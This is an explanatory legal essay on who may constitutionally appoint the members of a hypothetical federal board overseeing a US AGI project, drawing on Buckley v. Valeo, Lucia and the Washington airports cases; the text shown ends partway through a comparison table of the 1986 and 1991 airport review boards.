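# Who may appoint the members of a US AGI board: limits on selection by Congress and the courts

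## The Appointments Clause and the board it would govern

The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the US Constitution, sets out who may appoint federal officers. It covers cabinet secretaries, ambassadors and federal judges, as well as members of the boards and commissions that regulate areas such as stock markets, nuclear reactors and elections. The members of any new federal board with real power must also be appointed in one of the ways the Clause permits.

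If the United States ran its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human beings at all cognitive work, a board set up by Congress to oversee it would hold unusual power. Congress could try to keep one faction from controlling the board by letting the President choose some members, congressional leaders others, and judges the rest, but much of that plan conflicts with the Appointments Clause. The permitted parts may also offer less protection than they seem to, because under the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the President may dismiss most members of such boards at will.

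### The text and its two tracks

Under the Clause's default rule, the President "shall nominate" candidates and, "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate, shall appoint" them. This rule covers ambassadors, Supreme Court justices and "all other Officers of the United States" whose posts Congress creates by statute. As an exception, Congress "may by Law vest the Appointment of such inferior Officers ..." but nowhere else.

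According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), a guide for members of Congress, the "Courts of Law" include the ordinary federal courts and specialised tribunals that do purely judicial work, such as the US Tax Court. A department head can be a cabinet secretary or the leadership of a freestanding agency. That leadership can be a committee, as it is at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets.

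Jeffrey Wall, a former Justice Department lawyer, recounts the exception's history in the Heritage Foundation's *The Inferior Officers Appointments Clause*. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania proposed it on September 15, 1787, two days before the delegates signed the Constitution. James Madison thought it too narrow because he believed officials below the department heads should sometimes fill lesser posts themselves. The motion first failed on a tie, with five states for, five against and one divided, and passed only when the delegates voted again. The delegates never adopted Madison's wider version, so those lower officials were left off the list of who may appoint.

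Congress is not on the Appointments Clause's list of who may appoint officers. It creates the offices and sets their duties, terms, pay and reasonable qualifications. For inferior officers, it also decides which of the listed appointers will choose. But Congress may not choose the person itself. The Senate can reject a nominee but cannot put forward its own, and the House of Representatives has no part in appointments. *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, calls the list exclusive, meaning that Congress cannot authorize anyone else to appoint an officer. The Supreme Court had already enforced this limit in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) against the Federal Election Commission, some of whose members had been appointed by congressional leaders.

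The framers gave Congress no power to appoint officers partly because, as Heritage Foundation contributor Wall notes, they feared that legislators would put their political supporters into high posts and so weaken the President's control of the executive branch. They also wanted it to be clear who was responsible for an appointment. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that the President alone would be blamed for a bad nomination, and the Senate for rejecting a good one.

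### Officers and employees

These rules apply only to officers. Most federal workers are employees, and Congress can decide almost freely who hires them. So a board's designer needs to know whether its members would be officers or employees.

The Supreme Court gave the modern statement of the test in *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018). The SEC had accused Raymond Lucia of misleading prospective clients when he marketed a retirement strategy. An administrative law judge, a hearing official inside the agency, ruled against him and imposed $300,000 in penalties and a lifetime ban from the investment industry. The agency's staff, rather than its commissioners, had picked that judge. Lucia argued that the judge was an officer, whom staff had no power to appoint. The Court agreed, in a majority opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, and ordered a new hearing before someone else.

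Kagan drew on older cases to require that an officer hold a "continuing" position established by law and exercise "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States." Someone who doesn't meet both requirements is an employee, or perhaps only a contractor.

The civil surgeon in *United States v. Germaine* (1879) was clearly an employee rather than an officer. He was a doctor who examined pensioners only when the Commissioner of Pensions asked him to in a particular case. He kept no public place of business and drew a fee for each examination. The SEC's judges are clearly officers. They hold career posts created by statute, take testimony, rule on evidence and punish contempt, and their decisions become final if the commissioners decline to review them.

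A position can be continuing without being permanent. A seat with a fixed term qualifies if the next occupant takes over the same duties. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Test for Determining "Officer" Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) adds that Congress could not escape the Clause by letting a long-standing office expire and then renewing it at intervals. An AGI project might well have a planned end date. Even if Congress meant to dissolve the board when the project finished, the board would very probably count as continuing if its seats outlasted their first occupants and its work went on for years.

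"Significant authority" is vaguer, and the justices have declined to draw its exact boundary. They have recognised that it includes the powers to make rules, to enforce the law and to preside over adversarial hearings. Purely advisory work generally does not qualify. The Office of Legal Counsel believes the work of ordinary federal agents and government trial lawyers does not qualify either, because the law gives the relevant powers to their superiors, whom they only assist.

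Because the test depends on powers, a change in a body's powers can turn its members from employees into officers. When Congress wrote the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of health experts, into statute in 1999, the panel only gave advice and its members were employees. In 2010 Congress required private health insurers to cover certain services that the panel recommended. According to the Congressional Research Service, the members exercised significant authority from then on, so the Appointments Clause applied to them.

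Some justices would define "officer" differently. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, would include every federal civil official with an ongoing statutory duty, including clerks and record-keepers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have required the power to make final, binding decisions for the government. The members of a board that could halt an AGI project on its own authority would be officers even under Sotomayor's stricter standard, so the disagreement matters little for such a board.

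### Principal and inferior officers

Who may appoint an officer depends on whether the officer is principal or inferior. The President must nominate principal officers, and the Senate must confirm them. For inferior officers, Congress may instead give the power of appointment to the President alone, the courts of law or the heads of departments. Lawyers borrowed the phrase "principal officer", which does not appear in the Clause, from a neighbouring provision that lets the President demand written opinions from the head of each executive department.

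"Inferior" describes an officer's place in a chain of command. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court defined inferior officers as those whose work is "directed and supervised at some level" by people whom the President nominated and the Senate confirmed. Justia's *Appointments and Congressional Regulation of Offices* reproduces the Court's observation that the drafters could have written "lesser officer" if they had meant to distinguish officers by the importance of their work. An official with grave responsibilities can therefore be inferior if a confirmed superior oversees the work, though how much oversight is enough remains disputed.

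If the board's members answer to nobody below the President, the President must nominate them and the Senate must confirm them. If a Senate-confirmed official supervises them, Congress may instead let the President alone, a department head or, within limits, a court appoint them. Congressional leaders may not appoint them in either case.

These categories already feature in political disputes. After the White House dismissed members of the National Science Board, which sets policy for the National Science Foundation, it justified the firings by citing "constitutional questions" about whether appointees without Senate confirmation could exercise the board's powers. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) found this justification ironic, coming from an administration with little record of deferring to Congress. That criticism may be fair, but the legal question is real. Under the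 definitions above, the answer depends on what the board's members may do and who supervises them.

### Why divide the seats

If one person picks every member of a board, that person's allies control it from its first meeting. If three institutions each pick three of nine members, no institution's members can reach the five votes needed for a simple majority without help from another's. If decisions require seven votes, any three members who vote together can also block them. Madison likewise described the aim of the whole constitutional design as arranging offices so that "each may be a check on the other."

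Advanced AI makes the idea more urgent. A traditional coup needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which deals mainly with AI companies, warns that a small group in command of highly advanced systems could do without that cooperation. A board that decides when such systems run, and for what purpose, would be an attractive target for capture.

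*Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991) offers a serious argument against dividing appointments among the branches. In that case the Supreme Court attributed to the framers the belief that "widely distributed appointment power subverts democratic government." When few people can appoint, voters know whom to hold responsible. If the President, Congress and the courts each chose some members, a citizen angry about a five-to-four vote would have to work out which institutions' appointees formed the majority, and one of those institutions, the judiciary, never faces an election. Dividing appointments is meant to prevent capture, but the justices feared that it would leave nobody answerable. The Constitution already guards against capture by the President by letting the Senate reject nominees, though this protection is weak when the President's party controls the Senate.

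Members of Congress nonetheless often choose some of the members of federal bodies that only advise. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Membership and Appointment Authority to Advisory Commissions, Boards, and Groups* lists statutory groups on which members of Congress sit, or whose members they choose or recommend. The Clause does not prevent this, because people who only advise do not exercise significant authority. The difficulty arises when a board appointed in the same way also has the power to give orders.

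### The example board

Take, as a test case, a board of nine members that oversees a government AGI project. The President chooses three of them, congressional leaders choose three and federal judges choose three. The board has four powers:

1. It approves or refuses training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, and deployments of the finished models.
2. It issues rules that bind the project.
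3. It can order the project to shut down.
4. It inspects the project and reports what it finds.

Congress has not created the board, and the US national project it would oversee is also hypothetical. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, discusses several ways such a project might come about and lists who should lead it as an open question.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar board of civilian technical experts, with legal authority from an act of Congress. It would approve or refuse both training at each new threshold of computing power and the use of new models inside the project. Staff would have to present an affirmative case that a system was safe, and the most consequential decisions would need a supermajority. To limit the concentration of power, the board would stay out of strategy and diplomacy as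 far as possible.

On appointments, though, Hastings-Woodhouse follows a conventional model, that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members the President nominates and the Senate confirms. The Safety Board has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the President choose. Presidential nomination with Senate confirmation satisfies the Clause whether the members are principal or inferior officers. The example board keeps similar powers but divides the choice of members among the branches, which creates legal problems.

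The first three powers would almost certainly make the example board's members officers, even though the board would give orders to a government project and not to private citizens. In 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel said that the authority that marks an officer includes power to bind "the government itself." Executive branch lawyers have treated some internal functions, such as building security and mail, as too minor to count as significant authority, but partly because those functions involve no significant policymaking, and a decision to train or shut down an AGI system plainly does. Congressional leaders could, however, choose the members of a board with only the fourth power, inspection and reporting, because in *Buckley* the justices allowed people appointed outside the Clause to gather and publish information, much as a congressional committee does.

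## Appointment by congressional leaders: Buckley v. Valeo

*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) is the leading case on whether congressional leaders may fill seats on a powerful board. It concerned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers the laws on how federal candidates raise, spend and report money. Congress created the FEC in 1974 and let its own leaders choose most of the members. The Supreme Court held that a commission appointed this way could investigate and publish information, but could not make rules, decide who qualified for public money or sue people who broke the law.

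### The Commission of 1974

The President appointed two of the FEC's six voting members. The Speaker of the House appointed two on the recommendations of the House majority and minority leaders. The President pro tempore of the Senate, a senior senator who presides when the Vice President is away, appointed the other two on the recommendations of the Senate's party leaders. Both houses had to confirm all six, and no appointer could pick two people from the same party. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, both administrative officials of Congress, also sat on the Commission without a vote.

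Members served staggered six-year terms and decided by majority vote. The four whom congressional leaders chose could therefore outvote the President's two, although the rule about parties made it unlikely that they would often vote together.

This arrangement was a compromise. Under a 1971 law, the Clerk, the Secretary and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, had supervised campaign finance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Election Commission* (2015), Wayne Hays, who chaired the House committee responsible for campaign finance, firmly opposed giving the job to an independent agency. The Watergate scandal overcame his resistance. The campaign finance historian Robert Mutch says Congress grudgingly accepted the agency's independence but kept as much control as it could.

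Congress also had some reason to think the courts would allow this. As Law & Liberty's *Enforcing the Separation of Powers* points out, the Supreme Court had been very lenient about the separation of powers since the mid-1930s, and the main exception involved a President acting alone rather than a statute.

Senator James Buckley of New York, a presidential candidate, several political parties and others challenged the whole campaign finance law, largely on free speech grounds. Francis Valeo, one of the defendants, was a non-voting member of the FEC because he was Secretary of the Senate. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the way Congress had set up the FEC, reasoning that the agency's work was mainly legislative. It thought it was too early to rule on most of the agency's individual powers. The Supreme Court disagreed on January 30, 1976. Seven of the eight justices who took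 part joined the unsigned opinion's section on appointments.

### Why the leaders could not appoint

The justices first had to decide whether the commissioners were officers. Their opinion, which Justia reproduces, is the source of the "significant authority" test that Justice Kagan later applied in *Lucia*. The Court had already recognised a postmaster and the clerk of a district court, among others, as officers, and the justices reasoned that a commissioner who wrote the rules for federal campaigns was surely one too. The commissioners could not be employees, because employees work under officers and nobody in any branch could direct the commissioners' work.

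The Court did not need to decide whether the members of the Federal Election Commission were principal or inferior officers, because congressional leaders may appoint neither kind. Under the Appointments Clause, the Speaker and the President pro tempore could conceivably qualify only as "Heads of Departments." The Court read that phrase together with the neighbouring "Courts of Law" and reasoned that the drafters, who had named the courts expressly, would presumably have named Congress too if they had meant to include it. It concluded that the "Departments" had to be in the executive branch, or at least connected with it.

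The drafting history supported this reading. A draft of August 6, 1787 let the Senate appoint ambassadors and Supreme Court justices. The final text removed that power, and the Court concluded that the framers made the change to stop Congress from appointing officers.

The President's two appointees did not satisfy the Clause either, because the House had voted on them as well as the Senate. So if Congress adds a House vote to the ordinary procedure, it makes an otherwise lawful appointment invalid.

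The FEC's defenders argued that Congress must be able to appoint its own officers. The Court agreed that Congress could do so for legislative work, but the FEC's work went well beyond that.

They also argued that elections were special because the Constitution lets Congress regulate congressional elections, makes each house the judge of its own members' elections, and has Congress count the electoral votes for President. The Court answered that Congress has full authority in every field where it may legislate, so its power over elections was no different in kind. If power over a subject included the power to appoint the people who administer it, the Clause would have little effect. The powers to judge elections and count electoral votes let Congress settle particular results, much as a court would, but do not include a general power to choose regulators.

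The defenders' best argument was that letting the President choose all the enforcers of the campaign laws seemed unwise, because a President running for re-election has an obvious interest in who they are. The justices accepted that this worry was reasonable, but noted that anyone running against a sitting member of Congress had just as much reason to fear commissioners loyal to Congress. They held that such fears, "however rational," could not justify departing from the Constitution's text.

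This is not wholly convincing as policy. A commission with several appointers might ease both fears, since neither the President nor Congress would choose every member. But the Court based its decision on the Constitution, not on which design would work better. It held that the Constitution had already settled who appoints officers, and that Congress could not change this even if a field seemed too sensitive to leave to the President.

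The last defence relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass the laws it needs to carry out the federal government's powers. The Court replied that the power to create an office does not include the power to fill it. Just as Congress could not pass a bill of attainder, a law that punishes named people without trial, merely because it thought one necessary, it could not give itself a power of appointment that the Appointments Clause withholds.

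The FEC's intended independence did not justify letting congressional leaders appoint its members either. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court had let Congress limit the President's power to dismiss members of independent agencies, but it had described such an agency as independent of the executive "except in its selection." *Trump v. Slaughter* has since removed most of that protection from dismissal, but the rule about selection still stands.

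### Which powers the Commission could keep

The Court left the Commission in place and asked which of its powers people who were not officers could exercise. It found that they may help with functions that Congress could carry out by itself, and may work in areas far enough removed from administering and enforcing public law.

| Power | What the Commission could do | Could the 1974 members exercise it? |
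|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Receive, index and publish campaign finance reports | Yes |
| Investigation | Audit those reports and make field investigations | Yes |
| General information | Act as a national clearinghouse on running elections | Yes |
| Rulemaking | Write regulations under the campaign laws | No |
| Advisory opinions | Tell candidates whether a planned activity was lawful, with legal protection for those who relied on the answer | No |
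| Public funding | Decide which presidential candidates qualified for public money and certify payments to the Treasury | No |
| Convention spending | Allow a party to exceed the legal limit on its convention | No |
| Disqualification | Find that a candidate had failed to file a required report, which barred that person from later federal elections for a time | No |
| Civil enforcement | Sue violators in federal court | No |

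The Court upheld the FEC's powers of investigation and disclosure because Congress could give the same work to one of its own committees. The justices quoted *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), which explains that a legislature needs information to legislate wisely, that people often ignore requests for it, and that "some means of compulsion are essential." The FEC could take testimony under oath and issue subpoenas, though it had to ask a judge to enforce a subpoena if someone refused to comply. The Court did not rule separately on subpoenas or sworn testimony, but the passage it quoted strongly suggests that investigators chosen by Congress may compel people to give evidence.

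The Court readily concluded that people chosen by legislators could not hold the Commission's civil enforcement power. The Commission could sue without the Attorney General's agreement, and it alone decided when not to sue. The Court called a lawsuit "the ultimate remedy for a breach of the law," and the Constitution charges the President, not Congress, with seeing that the laws are faithfully executed.

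The justices acknowledged that the FEC's remaining powers, which were rulemaking, advisory opinions and decisions about eligibility, seemed more like legislating and judging than enforcement. They still held that only officers could exercise them, because each was a significant governmental duty under a public law and none merely helped Congress to legislate. Congress therefore can't avoid the Appointments Clause by giving a board work that resembles a legislature's or a court's. Congress's veto over the FEC's regulations did not change the result. The Court didn't decide whether that veto was valid, because the members appointed under the 1974 law could not make rules at all.

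The Court considered what it called representative examples of the FEC's powers, not every provision of the statute. *Buckley* is therefore a good guide to powers that resemble the FEC's, but a weaker guide to new kinds of power.

### How Congress rebuilt the Commission

The Court let the FEC's past decisions stand and gave Congress 30 days to fix the law. President Ford proposed that the President nominate all six members and the Senate confirm them. He asked Congress to act before the February 29 deadline, but it did not. The Court extended the deadline to March 22 and then refused a further delay.

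For the next two months, in the middle of the presidential primaries, the Federal Election Commission could do little more than collect and publish information. According to its *Annual Report 1976* (1977), it could not issue regulations, bring enforcement actions or certify the public money that matched candidates' private donations. Its staff kept processing applications so that payments could resume quickly.

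Congress took its full 12-day Easter recess even though the candidates were running short of money. TIME reported that several had stopped active campaigning and that Ronald Reagan had applied for $557,000 that he had no way to collect.

Ford signed the *Federal Election Campaign Act Amendments of 1976* on May 11. Congress had replaced the old appointment method with the one he proposed and added that no more than three of the six members could belong to one party. The act also required four votes for guidelines and the main enforcement steps, so that neither party could approve either alone. The Clerk and the Secretary kept their non-voting seats until 1993, when a federal appeals court held in *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* that their presence was unconstitutional.

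The new Commission took office on May 21. Ford had reappointed five of the previous members, including all four chosen by congressional leaders. The only newcomer, William Springer, took a seat that had belonged to one of the President's choices. The terms listed in the Federal Election Commission's biographies show who originally chose each member, because the 1974 law assigned a different length of first term to each seat.

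In the short run, then, *Buckley* changed who made the appointments much more than who served. Congressional leaders also kept some informal influence. In 2015 the Congressional Research Service wrote that they apparently still played a part in choosing commissioners. A President may lawfully choose to take their advice. But *Congressional Power Under the Appointments Clause After Buckley v. Valeo* (1977), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that the principles behind the ruling also restrict indirect attempts by Congress to influence appointments.

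Under the lawful design, seats stay empty if the President nominates nobody or the Senate does not act, a weakness the 1974 design might have reduced. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) reported that the FEC had only two members left before the November midterms, too few to enforce the law. Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026) reported that on December 1 a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full Senate on a party-line vote. If the Senate confirms both and the two sitting members stay, the Commission will have exactly the four members it needs to act. Under the 1974 rules, congressional leaders could have proposed people for four of the six seats without waiting for the President, though both houses would still have had to confirm them.

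### Seats that congressional leaders may still fill

*Buckley* left Congress free to appoint people who study a problem and report on it, and it has continued to do so.

The US Commission on Civil Rights, which investigates discrimination and voting-rights complaints, has eight members. The President appoints four, the President pro tempore of the Senate two and the Speaker of the House two. The commission can hold hearings and subpoena witnesses, and it reports to the President and Congress, but it cannot order anyone to stop discriminating.

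Congressional leaders choose every member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which studies the security implications of trade with China. Each party's leaders in each house pick three of the twelve members. The commission holds hearings and sends Congress an annual report with nonbinding recommendations.

The US Commission on International Religious Freedom comes closer to affecting a government decision. Under the 1998 law that created it, the President appoints three of its nine members and congressional leaders appoint the other six. It recommends which countries the United States should designate as severe violators of religious freedom, a label that can lead to sanctions. But the President makes the designation and may reject the recommendation.

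These three bodies show that Congress can divide appointments quite freely, and can even give all of them to its own leaders, as long as someone else makes any decision with legal force. Members of such a body can still have real influence by uncovering facts that an agency would rather keep quiet, publishing them under an official name, and making it harder for the President to do nothing.

The Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* cited this part of *Buckley* for the point that the discretion to sue lies at the core of executive power. It also cited *Buckley*'s contrast between that discretion and "investigative and informative" powers to support the view that not every office Congress creates carries executive power.

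The second citation offers limited support for commissions that only investigate. It comes in a passage where the justices said they did not need to define the limits of executive power, and Justice Thomas joined all of the majority opinion except that part. The majority's other examples of bodies without executive power were the Boy Scouts, a society of florists and Georgetown University, all of which hold charters from Congress. None resembles a government inspectorate with subpoena power. *Buckley* itself remains the stronger authority for such an inspectorate.

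### When a report has legal force

The difficult cases involve a body that only makes findings, but whose findings have consequences under another law. The FEC had several such powers in 1974.

Disqualification is the clearest example. After a hearing, the Commission could find that a candidate had not filed a required report. Under the statute, that finding alone barred the candidate from federal elections until a year after the end of the term he or she had sought, which could mean about seven years for a Senate candidate. The candidate could ask a court to review the finding, but no other official had to approve it first. The Court included this power among those that only officers may exercise.

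Advisory opinions were a less obvious case because they penalized no one. A candidate asked whether a plan was legal, and the Commission answered. But the law presumed that anyone who followed the answer in good faith had complied, so the opinion changed that person's legal position. The appeals court had thought it harmless for the Commission to tell the public how it understood the law, but had not decided whether those views could be given effect in later court cases. The Supreme Court held that only officers could issue the opinions described in the statute.

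The Federal Election Commission's response suggests that the legal effect was what mattered. During the two months it lacked full powers, the Commission stopped issuing binding advisory opinions, but its staff answered some questions with "Opinions of Counsel" instead. These gave candidates legal guidance without the legal protection. No court ruled on the substitute, so it is evidence of how the Commission understood *Buckley*, not of what the justices would have allowed.

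The Court applied a similar idea in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). Congress had required the Comptroller General to report how much federal spending to cut, and the President then had to order those cuts. The justices treated preparing the report as executing the law, and held that Congress could not give that task to an official it had the power to remove.

A useful test is whether someone with lawful authority can decline to act on the report. The President can decline to follow a recommendation on religious freedom, but could not decline to carry out the Comptroller General's list of cuts. If the law required an AGI project to shut down whenever its inspectors found a model dangerous, those inspectors would need to be officers, so congressional leaders could not choose them.

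Some reports fall between these examples. Congress might require an agency to answer a report in public within 30 days, or to hold a hearing on it. *Buckley* does not decide whether congressional appointees could trigger such a duty. They probably could, since the agency would remain free to reach its own conclusion and the report would mainly inform Congress and the public. A duty to suspend the activity until the agency had answered would be much riskier, because even a short suspension has legal force and the congressional appointees would in practice have ordered it.

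## Members of Congress and binding lists: the Washington airports cases

*Buckley* stopped congressional leaders from appointing the members of a board that gives orders, but did not settle whether Congress could keep control less directly. Congress might put some of its own members on a board and declare that they serve as private individuals. Or it might let someone else appoint the members from a binding list that its leaders supply.

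When Congress transferred control of Washington's two airports to a regional authority in 1986, it required a review board made up of members of Congress chosen from binding lists. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the scheme by six votes to three in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). Congress then removed what looked like the worst features, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the revised scheme in *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994).

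Both decisions rest on the separation of powers, the principle that keeps each branch out of the others' work, rather than on the Appointments Clause. They limit what Congress may do through people it controls, even if nobody has established that those people are federal officers.

### Three drafts and a veto

The federal government built and ran Washington National Airport, close to the centre of the capital, and Dulles, a larger airport in rural Virginia. By the 1980s both needed building work that the federal budget could not cover. The Secretary of Transportation wanted to lease them to an authority, created by Virginia and the District of Columbia, that could pay for the work by selling tax-exempt bonds. State and local leaders would choose most of the authority's board of directors.

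The Senate passed a bill to do this. But House members worried that an independent authority would move flights from National to Dulles, so the aviation subcommittee's staff drafted three versions of a review board that could veto the authority's decisions. *Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (D.C. Cir. 1990), an earlier ruling in the same dispute, describes the drafts and the advice that John Bolton, then an assistant attorney general, gave on each.

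In one draft, Congress would create the board, with three members from each house and the Comptroller General. Bolton called this clearly unconstitutional because the board would in effect be a congressional committee that could overturn decisions without passing a law. Another draft required Virginia and the District to create the board under their own law, but the two houses would still appoint its congressional members. Bolton thought this change made little difference. In the remaining draft, the authority's directors would choose the members from names submitted by congressional leaders, and the members would serve as individuals representing airport users. He considered that version acceptable, though not free from doubt, and advised Congress to keep its institutional role as small as possible.

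Congress enacted the version Bolton had accepted, with minor changes. The Board of Review had nine seats, all for members of Congress serving "in their individual capacities." Eight had to come from four named committees responsible for transport or spending, and the ninth seat alternated between the houses. The directors appointed the members from lists provided by the Speaker and the President pro tempore. Members from Maryland, Virginia and the District, who represented the people living under the flight paths, could not serve.

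The Board could veto the authority's budget, bond issues, regulations, master plan and choice of chief executive. Congress also required the authority to issue a regulation for any change in the airports' opening hours or the types of aircraft they served, so the Board could veto those changes too.

In 1988 the directors adopted a master plan with a new terminal at National, and the Board voted not to disapprove it. Residents who objected to the noise sued. Because the Board had never used its veto, the Supreme Court had to explain how the veto power could have harmed them. It reasoned that the directors had drawn up the plan knowing that the Board could reject it, and compared the threat of a veto to the sword hanging over Damocles. The same idea, that a power can shape decisions without being used, was decisive in the later case about the redesigned board.

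### Why the Board was an agent of Congress

The authority argued that the Board was not a federal body, because Virginia and the District had created the authority, the authority's bylaws had created the Board, and the Board's members acted for airport users. If that was right, the Constitution's limits on Congress did not apply.

Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote for the majority, gave little weight to this paperwork. The Supreme Court reasoned that Congress had demanded the Board as a condition of the lease and had specified its powers in detail. The Board also protected a federal interest, because the government depended on the airports, especially Congress, whose members had to travel constantly between Washington and their districts.

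For Stevens, the most important fact was that only members of Congress could serve. The law required almost all of them to sit on the committees that dealt with aviation or its funding, but it did not require them to use the airports. That made it hard to believe they were acting as private travellers. During the House debate, one representative praised the arrangement because "Congress retains its control without spending a dime."

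Stevens also examined who could choose and remove the Board's members. The directors had to pick from the leaders' lists, and the leaders did not have to offer more names than there were vacancies, so they could list just nine people for nine seats. Stevens contrasted this with laws under which the President only has to consider a list of recommendations.

On the majority's reading, Congress could remove a Board member because each house controls its own committee assignments, and a member who lost the relevant committee seat would lose the Board seat too. The majority considered it irrelevant that Congress was unlikely to punish anyone this way.

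The D.C. Circuit later stressed that none of these facts alone settles whether a body is an agent of Congress. Courts look at them together and ask how the arrangement works in practice.

The authority also cited *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) to argue that the separation of powers did not bar the review board. In that case, the justices let Congress withhold some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to drink, even assuming Congress could not set a national drinking age itself. The authority argued that Congress could likewise make a review board a condition of a lease.

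Stevens replied that *Dole* concerned the division of power between Washington and the states. A state can protect its own powers and may bargain some of them away. The separation of powers protects the whole public, so Virginia could not waive it in exchange for an airport. The D.C. Circuit had said more directly that Virginia and the District could not authorize Congress to do what the Constitution forbids.

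### Unlawful whether executive or legislative

The Board's power to veto an airport's budget can look executive, because it resembles a management decision, or legislative, because it lets members of Congress block someone else's decision. The D.C. Circuit had called the power "quintessentially executive," but the Supreme Court declined to choose, because the Board was unlawful on either view. Congress's agents may not exercise executive power, and if the power is legislative, Congress must exercise it by passing a bill through both houses (bicameralism) and presenting it to the President to sign or veto (presentment).

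Stevens took this dilemma from three earlier cases. *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928) arose when the Philippines was a US territory governed under a law that incorporated the separation of powers. The Philippine legislature had let a committee of three, two of them legislators, vote the government's shares in certain companies. The justices held that managing those companies was executive work, which legislators could not do. The case also undermined any suggestion that Congress had more freedom in running the airports because it was acting as a landlord, since a government that manages its property is still governing.

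*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the budget case, extended the rule from legislators to officials they control. The President appoints the Comptroller General, but the justices thought that Congress's power to remove him, by impeachment or by resolution, made him subservient to Congress even if the two were on good terms. Congress cannot execute the laws itself, so it cannot give that job to an official it controls.

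The legislative side of the dilemma comes from *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress had let the Attorney General allow a deportable person to stay in the United States, but it had also let either house cancel that decision by its own vote. The Court held that such a vote was legislation because it altered the legal rights of someone outside Congress, so it had to pass both houses and go to the President. Once Congress has delegated a decision to the executive, it must accept the result unless it changes the law.

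The residents relied on both lines of cases, so they seemed to have to argue that the same veto was both executive and legislative. The D.C. Circuit saw no contradiction. Congress must either stay out of decisions it has delegated or pass a new law, and the Board of Review was an attempt to avoid that choice.

The Constitution expressly lets one house of Congress act alone in a few cases. The House may impeach an official, and the Senate may reject a nominee or a treaty. The Supreme Court acknowledged these exceptions, but the Constitution contains no similar provision for managing airports.

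Stevens conceded that this Board might be harmless. He worried more about what Congress would do next if the Court approved it. The federal government gives states money and property for many purposes, usually with conditions. If Congress could require a review board each time, members of Congress could supervise almost any national policy that states help to carry out, without passing another law.

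### Justice White's dissent

Justice Byron White dissented, as he had in *Chadha*. He thought the Supreme Court was destroying a sensible experiment. In an unusual alliance, Chief Justice William Rehnquist, a leading conservative, and Justice Thurgood Marshall, a leading liberal, both joined him.

White objected that the Court had never before used the separation of powers to strike down a body created under state law, and that Virginia and the District had accepted the terms freely. He added that the framers had considered and rejected a ban on members of Congress holding state office, and that several members of the First Congress had also been state legislators or judges. If Virginia could have put members of Congress on an airport board on its own initiative, White could not see why doing so became unconstitutional when Congress suggested it.

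White also disputed that Congress controlled the board's members. No provision let Congress dismiss them, and the directors had passed resolutions allowing themselves to remove a member for cause. The six-year terms spanned three Congresses, which suggested that a member could stay on the board after leaving a congressional committee. He read the law to let the directors reject every name on a list and wait for better ones.

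This last argument was plausible, but the directors had never tested it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* (1991), which also defended the Board, said that the authority assumed it could ask for other names but chose not to when it received the original lists.

The Department's defence was narrower than White's. Its lawyers accepted that creation by a state was not enough on its own, since such a rule would open what they called a massive loophole. They relied instead on the unusually heavy personal use of the airports by members of Congress. The residents answered that the members were not typical passengers, because they had reserved parking spaces.

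White answered the fear that Congress would copy the Board elsewhere by arguing that the President could veto any scheme that threatened executive power. Later in 1991, Congress passed a new version of the Board. President George H. W. Bush said that it violated the Appointments Clause, but he signed the law containing it and left the matter to the courts. This weakened White's argument, because a President who wants the rest of a bill may well accept an unconstitutional board along with it.

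White made a stronger argument when he asked why the majority had avoided the most relevant text, the Incompatibility Clause of Article I, which bars anyone who holds a federal office from serving in Congress. He argued that this clause would have decided the case if the Board really exercised federal executive power. He suspected that the justices in the majority avoided the clause because they were uncomfortable with their own claim that the Board's power was federal.

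In a footnote, the Supreme Court said it did not need to decide whether the method of appointment violated the Appointments Clause, and it expressed no opinion on the question. So the Court did not hold that a binding list from congressional leaders violates the clause. It treated the list as evidence that Congress controlled the Board.

The Board would probably have failed under the Appointments Clause, though. The U.S. Department of Justice had conceded that if the Board's authority was federal, the arrangement would violate that clause, the Incompatibility Clause and the separation of powers. The majority then found that the authority was federal.

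### The redesign of 1991

Congress passed a new version of the law within six months of the ruling. It dropped the veto and the requirement that Board members sit in Congress, but it kept the leaders' lists and gave the Board a power to delay.

| Feature | Board of 1986 | Board of 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could serve | Members of Congress, eight of the nine from named committees | Frequent users of the airports with experience of aviation and of airport users' needs, registered to vote outside Maryland, Virginia and the District |
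| Who chose them | The directors, from the leaders' lists | The directors, from the leaders' lists, with a right to ask for more names |
| Removal | Loss of a committee seat, on the Supreme Court's reading | A two-thirds vote of the directors, for cause |
| Main power | Veto | Recommendations, with a long wait if the directors rejected them |
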